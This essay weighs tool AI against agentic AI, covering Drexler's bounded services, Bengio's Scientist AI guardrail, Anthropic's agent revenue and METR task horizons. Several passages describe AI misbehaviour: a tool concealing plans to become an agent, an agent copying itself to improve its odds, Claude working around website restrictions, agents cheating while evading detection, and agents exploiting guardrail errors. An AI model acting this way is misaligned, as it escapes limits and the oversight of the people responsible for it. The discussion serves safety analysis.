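One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that keeps going. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan could still be "turn me into an agent". This is correct, but a person still has to accept the plan, and it is easy to recognise when the tool states it openly.

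The same commenter noted that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Google Maps is safe in this respect because it can only choose among roads. Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that searches through plans of every kind, including plans that change the tool. A system that only ranks routes or estimates the probability of a statement doesn't do that search unless someone builds it in.

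Other commenters objected that the argument never defines when a tool becomes an agent, and that tools may improve gradually without any sudden change. Armstrong answered that the distinction is clear at the extremes but unclear in between. He could construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, but he acknowledged that the real question is how far it generalises.

Armstrong suggests, more alarmingly, that a tool might hide this part of its plan. Drexler (2019) explains in *Reframing Superintelligence* that whether the tool has a reason to do so depends on how its designers score advice. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points if the client follows it, and that an honest description persuades the client 40 per cent of the time and a misleading one 90 per cent.

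| How designers score the advice | Honest description | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|
| By the expected result | 40 | 90 |
| By the result if the client accepts | 100 | 100 |

Scoring plans by the result they would have if the client accepted them removes the reward for deception that comes from scoring them by their expected result. "Make me an agent" could still be the top plan, so people still need to judge the plans themselves. Drexler also warns that competition may undo the benefit. If developers succeed by selling the most popular advice, the market will favour advice that appeals to people, even when it harms them.

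One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is a more realistic worry than a tool that tries to free itself. A firm might stop reviewing the tool's searches, then its small edits, then its payments under $50. Each step would save money, and the firm would end up with an agent without having decided to build one.

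### Bounded services

Drexler disputes that customers need a general agent. They value results such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a patient's care, and no single result requires every skill an AI could have. The collection of limited services he proposes could match a general agent's range if AI can also develop new services on request. Some of these services would be agents, so Drexler can accept Gwern's claim that agents outcompete tools and deny only that the winning agents must have broad, lasting goals.

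Drexler also thinks that oversight slows work less than it seems to. People can take part in each step, set the goals, or monitor the process from outside, and only the first necessarily slows the work. In the example, a manager who sets the task and reads a log afterwards adds nothing to the 17 minutes, but learns of any harmful step too late to stop it. His argument is about basic research on AI methods, which has little direct effect on the world, and he says that applications raise different concerns.

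Some decisions leave plenty of time for human judgement. Drexler expects people to hand over tactical control where responses must be fast, but sees little pressure to hand over strategy. The approval example supports this, since a two-minute review greatly delays a 10-second step, but a week of review adds little to a three-year drug trial.

Thinking Complete (2019) objects that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Writing a critique of Drexler, for example, meant keeping an overall impression of his ideas in mind nearly all the time. Developers might also produce the most capable AI by training agents freely in simulated worlds. Selling such an agent as a "service" would not bound its goals.

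Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI how tempting* (2022) leans towards Drexler's view because intelligence is the hard part and agency is more like writing a good prompt. If so, services could contain nearly all the valuable intelligence, but anyone with access to that intelligence could easily add agency. Drexler similarly accepts that advanced services could build a general agent, and he thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. His argument shows that firms have less reason to build such agents than Gwern suggests, but it leaves open how to stop people who want one anyway.

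### How much agency customers want

Grace argues that customers may prefer a middling degree of agency. The extremes are a thermostat and a system that keeps a room at the right temperature by any effective means, including rebuilding the house, influencing the culture and founding a mining empire. Customers want more agency than a thermostat has, because a system that can work out the steps for itself saves them the trouble, but they don't want a system that would go as far as founding a mining empire.

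Grace describes systems between the two, which usually bring about a result without searching for every possible way to achieve it. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation. It would tidy the house reliably but would have no tendency to invent strange new methods or redesign itself. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

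This is a strong objection to the idea that competition pushes agency to its limit. If extreme agents tend to cause disasters, milder versions should cause smaller failures that annoy their owners, and owners will avoid those agents. This works best when failures appear early and harm the customer, but it works badly for harm to others, as Grace acknowledges, and for an agent that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave.

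The level of autonomy people prefer can also rise. People give narrow instructions partly because they expect an assistant to do poor work on anything broader. A client who trusts an assistant with travel bookings may later hand over the household budget, then the investments. The assistant's access and authority can keep growing even if each task has limits.

### Bengio's concession

Wiblin says the demand for agents was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI. In the interview, Bengio conceded that the world is demanding and building agents with goals, and said he could have explained his plan better. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had already presented non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents, but by 2026 an agent had become an explicit stage of Bengio's programme.

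The guardrail comes first, and it also makes commercial sense. The firm described earlier expects to lose $100 per run and won't pay $200 for approval. If an automatic check costs $20 and catches 90 per cent of errors, the firm's total cost falls from $100 to $30, which is $20 for the check plus $10 in expected losses. The firm would therefore buy the check even if no law required it, and the expected harm to others would fall from $500 to $50. If the check takes as long as the step it examines, the task takes 33 minutes instead of 17.

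These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many errors LawZero's guardrail will catch. Bengio roughly agrees that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the cost of computing, though he thinks one that specialises in predicting harm could cost less. He expects the first customers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where unreliable agents can seriously harm their own users.

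Bengio admits that even a guardrail makes an "agentic choice", though its only goal is to avoid harm. The next stage, in which the Predictor's answers guide an agent's actions, is much more agentic.

Bengio wants one developer to train the agent and its guardrail together, as a single network, so that the developer can avoid reinforcing the agent's choices in areas where the guardrail is unsure. He thinks a guardrail has no hope against a separately trained agent that learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. This makes the order of his programme awkward, because the product that is easiest to sell, a guardrail around another company's agent, lacks the protection he considers most important for a very capable agent.

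### What remains of the non-agentic goal

If Bengio's agent works as planned, it would still differ from an ordinary agent. Its knowledge would come from a network trained without rewards for results in the world, and its goal would be in the scaffold's question to that network, where people can read and change it. In an ordinary agent, reinforcement learning can leave goals in parameters that nobody can read.

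But an explicit goal can also create a reason to seek power. Suppose the goal is to finish a week-long project, and the Predictor's honest estimate of success is 95 per cent if the agent first copies itself to another computer and 80 per cent if it doesn't. A scaffold that picks the action most likely to succeed will copy the agent, even without a hidden motive. Only the safety goal can rule this out, and it will do so only if people have described the harm well enough and the estimate of harm is accurate for the very actions that the search favours.

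The original aim was to avoid that search. After the concession, this aim applies in full only where it is practical for people to carry out the actions themselves, as in much of science, medicine and public policy. In these fields, a slower adviser with no stake in the outcome may be worth more than a fast agent. For work that consists of thousands of small steps, the non-agentic Predictor becomes a component of a larger system, whose safety depends on what people build around the Predictor.

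Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's mathematics can extend to such an agent, though its published theorem does not cover one. He expects developing the agent to take "more years than months". It would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford, so a company, a government or a wealthy donor would have to pay. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current AI race might gamble on a different method. Bengio found this plausible, but would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the work, so that no single company or country controls the result.

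## What companies have built and customers have bought

If Gwern is right, we should expect companies to turn their chatbots into agents and customers to pay for the change. Both have happened since early 2025, most visibly in programming. It is much harder to tell from sales figures why customers buy agents, or what else they might have bought.

### From chat to action

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes descriptions of two agents that Anthropic sells, taken from the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Claude Code, released as a preview in February 2025, plans, writes, tests and debugs programs. Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, reads files, operates other applications and carries out office tasks that take many steps. According to the filing, customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code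 at the same stage.

In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Cowork with Claude.ai, its chat service. A user can now ask a question and, in the same conversation, hand over the task that the answer suggests. Customers choose between a tool and an agent with every task instead of when they pay, and handing over the work usually saves some effort. The firm in the previous section came to depend on an agent in much the same way, through a series of small savings.

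The merger also makes it harder to measure how much people use agents, since one subscription now covers both kinds of use.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

AI companies often report annualised revenue, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

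That total combines chat subscriptions, agents, and access to models that other firms build into their own products. Claude Code has the clearest revenue figures of any single agent. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investor site Inter Capital. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, also gives $2.5 billion. The table's figures for Anthropic as a whole come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), the website The State of AI, and Todd.

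| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | – | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | – |
| September 2026 | About $65 billion | – |

In February 2026, Claude Code brought in about 18 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The share from all agents was higher, though it is unclear by how much, because other firms build agents on Anthropic's models and pay for the model, not for Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $5 billion between the end of December and February, while Claude Code's rose by $1.5 billion over a slightly longer period. Direct sales of Claude Code therefore account for at most about 30 per cent of that growth. According to Futurum Group, the later jump to $47 billion came mainly from business customers and Claude Code.

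Revenue exaggerates how often people use agents. Firms that buy access to a model generally pay for each token, and agents use far more tokens than chat does. Suppose a chat question takes 1,000 tokens and an agent's task takes 500,000. An employee who asks 20 questions a day and hands over one task uses chat 20 times as often, but the agent accounts for 96 per cent of the bill.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. According to Anthropic's filing, a task costs about 40 per cent less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5. Customers who switch must run about 67 per cent more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before, so the amount of work agents do can grow much faster than revenue.

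Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its revenue look larger than that of competitors who report net revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $25, Anthropic records the full $100 rather than its own $75. Adding Anthropic's figures to another company's may therefore mix two methods.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, 45 per cent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from roughly 150 per cent to 45 per cent. Mowshowitz mainly blames unpopular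 Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Both are reasons to switch to another company's agents, and neither suggests that customers have lost interest in agents.

Spending is also very uneven. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user of Claude who doesn't write code, which is less than the $60-an-hour reviewer in the previous section earns in 75 minutes. But 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000. So far, the commercial case for agents is strong in programming and unproven in most other office work.

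### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a human expert needs rather than the time the agent takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

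In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

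METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

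An agent that fails half the time can still be worth buying if its work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes an employee 40 hours. The agent attempts it, the employee checks the result in 2 hours, and if it is wrong the employee does the task from scratch. On average this takes

2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22 hours

If checking takes 25 hours, the average is 45, and the firm would do better without the agent. Programmers can often check code by running tests, which helps explain why they were the first to buy agents in large numbers. A legal strategy or a plan for a new product is much harder to check.

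Customers who can't easily check an agent's work need a more reliable agent, which limits them to much shorter tasks. The 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd.

The exact figures are unreliable. For the 12-hour estimate, Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had guessed the human time for many of them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to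 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive but has little effect on the recent gains, which are all on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

Results are weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Claude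 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest overall scores on its index of AI capabilities.

These measurements confirm that agents can do long tasks, as Gwern expected, but they don't test Gwern's other claim, that acting makes a system better at thinking. To test that, METR would have to compare each agent with a similar model trained only to give advice, on tasks where a person carried out the advice.

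### Most workplaces have changed little

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 per cent of US employees use AI daily. The survey covers all kinds of AI and counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a day the same as someone who supervises five agents all day. Todd estimates that 5.7 per cent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, a small share but more than most forecasters had expected. Todd sees no large effect yet on employment or economic output.

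In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. That share hadn't risen, even though AI companies' revenue had multiplied over the same period. The new spending may come largely from firms that were already benefiting, or the gains may take more than a year to appear in the accounts. Some firms may also be buying agents because their competitors do, which would make current sales a poor guide to future ones.

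AI companies need sales to keep growing. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates of how much the industry must earn each year by 2030 to justify its investment in data centres. The estimates range from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion, about five to six times current revenue even on a generous count. If companies miss that target, investors may stop paying for ever larger models. The target gives companies a strong reason to sell AI that does whole jobs instead of AI that gives advice, because an employer will pay more for finished work than for a better search engine.

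Some of the most valuable AI, however, only predicts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves national weather services, has run an AI forecasting model alongside its physical simulations since 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Neither system needs goals or the means to act to be useful. AlphaFold's predictions are free to look up, so revenue does not reflect most of their value.

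These successes are good evidence that non-agentic AI is worth building. They are weaker evidence that the Scientist AI would work, because it is supposed to answer questions about everything. A weather model predicts a few physical quantities from decades of measurements, and its developers don't have to work out what "temperature" means or whether a source was lying. Such predictors also don't replace agents, because the two can be used together. A drug company, for example, can have an agent plan its experiments and consult AlphaFold.

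### What agents have cost

Companies that sell agents have had trouble with their own agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

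Other incidents were more serious. Bengio wrote in September that agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that some had tried to avoid detection while cheating on their tasks. Regulators and campaigners have responded. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, according to Claims Journal, non-profits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers in California to stop them developing more advanced models.

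There is little sign that any of this has slowed sales of agents. Anthropic's suspension applied to its own evaluations, not to the agents its customers use, and the company began merging its chat and agent products the same month Bengio wrote about the incidents. An internal restriction also costs a company little compared with withdrawing a product. Investigations and lawsuits could become expensive enough to change this, but the Commission has not yet opened its investigations and the courts have not ruled.

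The clearest slowdown came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay postpones a more capable agent but does not change the kind of system Anthropic intends to build.

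Anthropic's filing suggests why one company alone is unlikely to make a larger change. Mowshowitz reads the filing as treating misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary business risk. The core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the filing warns that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails at this. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study which found that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a company that gave up agents would lose a product and also fall behind in research.

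Bengio wants companies to do the opposite. He told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design the next generation is "the most crazy, dangerous bet". Wiblin expected companies to do it anyway and to justify it by saying the AI had monitored itself and found nothing wrong. The cost calculation in the previous section would lead us to expect more monitoring, because a cheap automatic check lets a firm keep its agents. More monitoring also creates a market for what LawZero wants to sell first.

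### LawZero's money and customers

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant. The summary of Wiblin's interview from April 2026 puts the total raised at about $35 million. The two figures may be in different currencies. At their July rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $40 million every three and a half hours.

Training a Predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero has raised less than $40 million and hopes to raise hundreds of millions with help from governments. Its current funding is enough for theory, small experiments and a guardrail built from an existing model, but not for testing whether the full design can match the best agents.

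The leading companies could easily pay for such a test. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $1 billion experiment would use less than 1 per cent of it. Bengio says competition, rather than a lack of money, holds them back, and that the Scientist AI could reuse nearly all the techniques and data behind today's models. Wiblin gave the example of a company that moves a fifth of its staff to the project and falls behind its competitors when the project fails.

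This commercial pressure stops companies from finding out whether a different design would serve customers just as well, so it differs slightly from the one Gwern describes. A simpler explanation is that the companies' researchers have looked at the idea and don't expect it to work. The theorem about the Predictor appeared only in July 2026 and depends on quantities that nobody can measure, so a company could reasonably wait for experimental results.

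No leading company or government appears to have adopted the Scientist AI or any other general non-agentic design. For now this is weak evidence about demand, because LawZero will not demonstrate its first products until 2027. Governments have adopted narrow predictors, such as the weather model, where these work better than the previous method. Doing so didn't require them to give up agents. ARIA, by contrast, had hoped that developers would accept real limits on how they used powerful AI, and has concluded that they won't.

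### A comparison that nobody has made

Customers have chosen between agents and chatbots from companies that were putting most of their effort into agents. They have never been able to buy a general adviser with comparable investment and good evidence that it was honest. The popularity of agents therefore doesn't prove that such an adviser would fail, though there are also no sales to suggest that it would succeed.

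A company could answer part of the question by offering the same model to two randomly chosen groups of business customers for a year. In one group the model would carry out tasks, and in the other it would recommend each step for employees to take. The company would then compare how much work each group finished, what their errors cost, and how many customers renewed. The agents would probably win easily in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and the steps are short. In hospitals or drug development, where people have to make the final decisions anyway, the difference might be small enough for a safer product to win.

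Even this would test only Gwern's argument about speed, because both groups would use a model trained with reward. Someone would have to pay to train a Predictor without reward to find out whether it could give equally good advice.

LawZero's guardrail will provide some evidence sooner. If banks buy it, that will show they are willing to pay for honest predictions about harm, although they will be buying them to run more agents.
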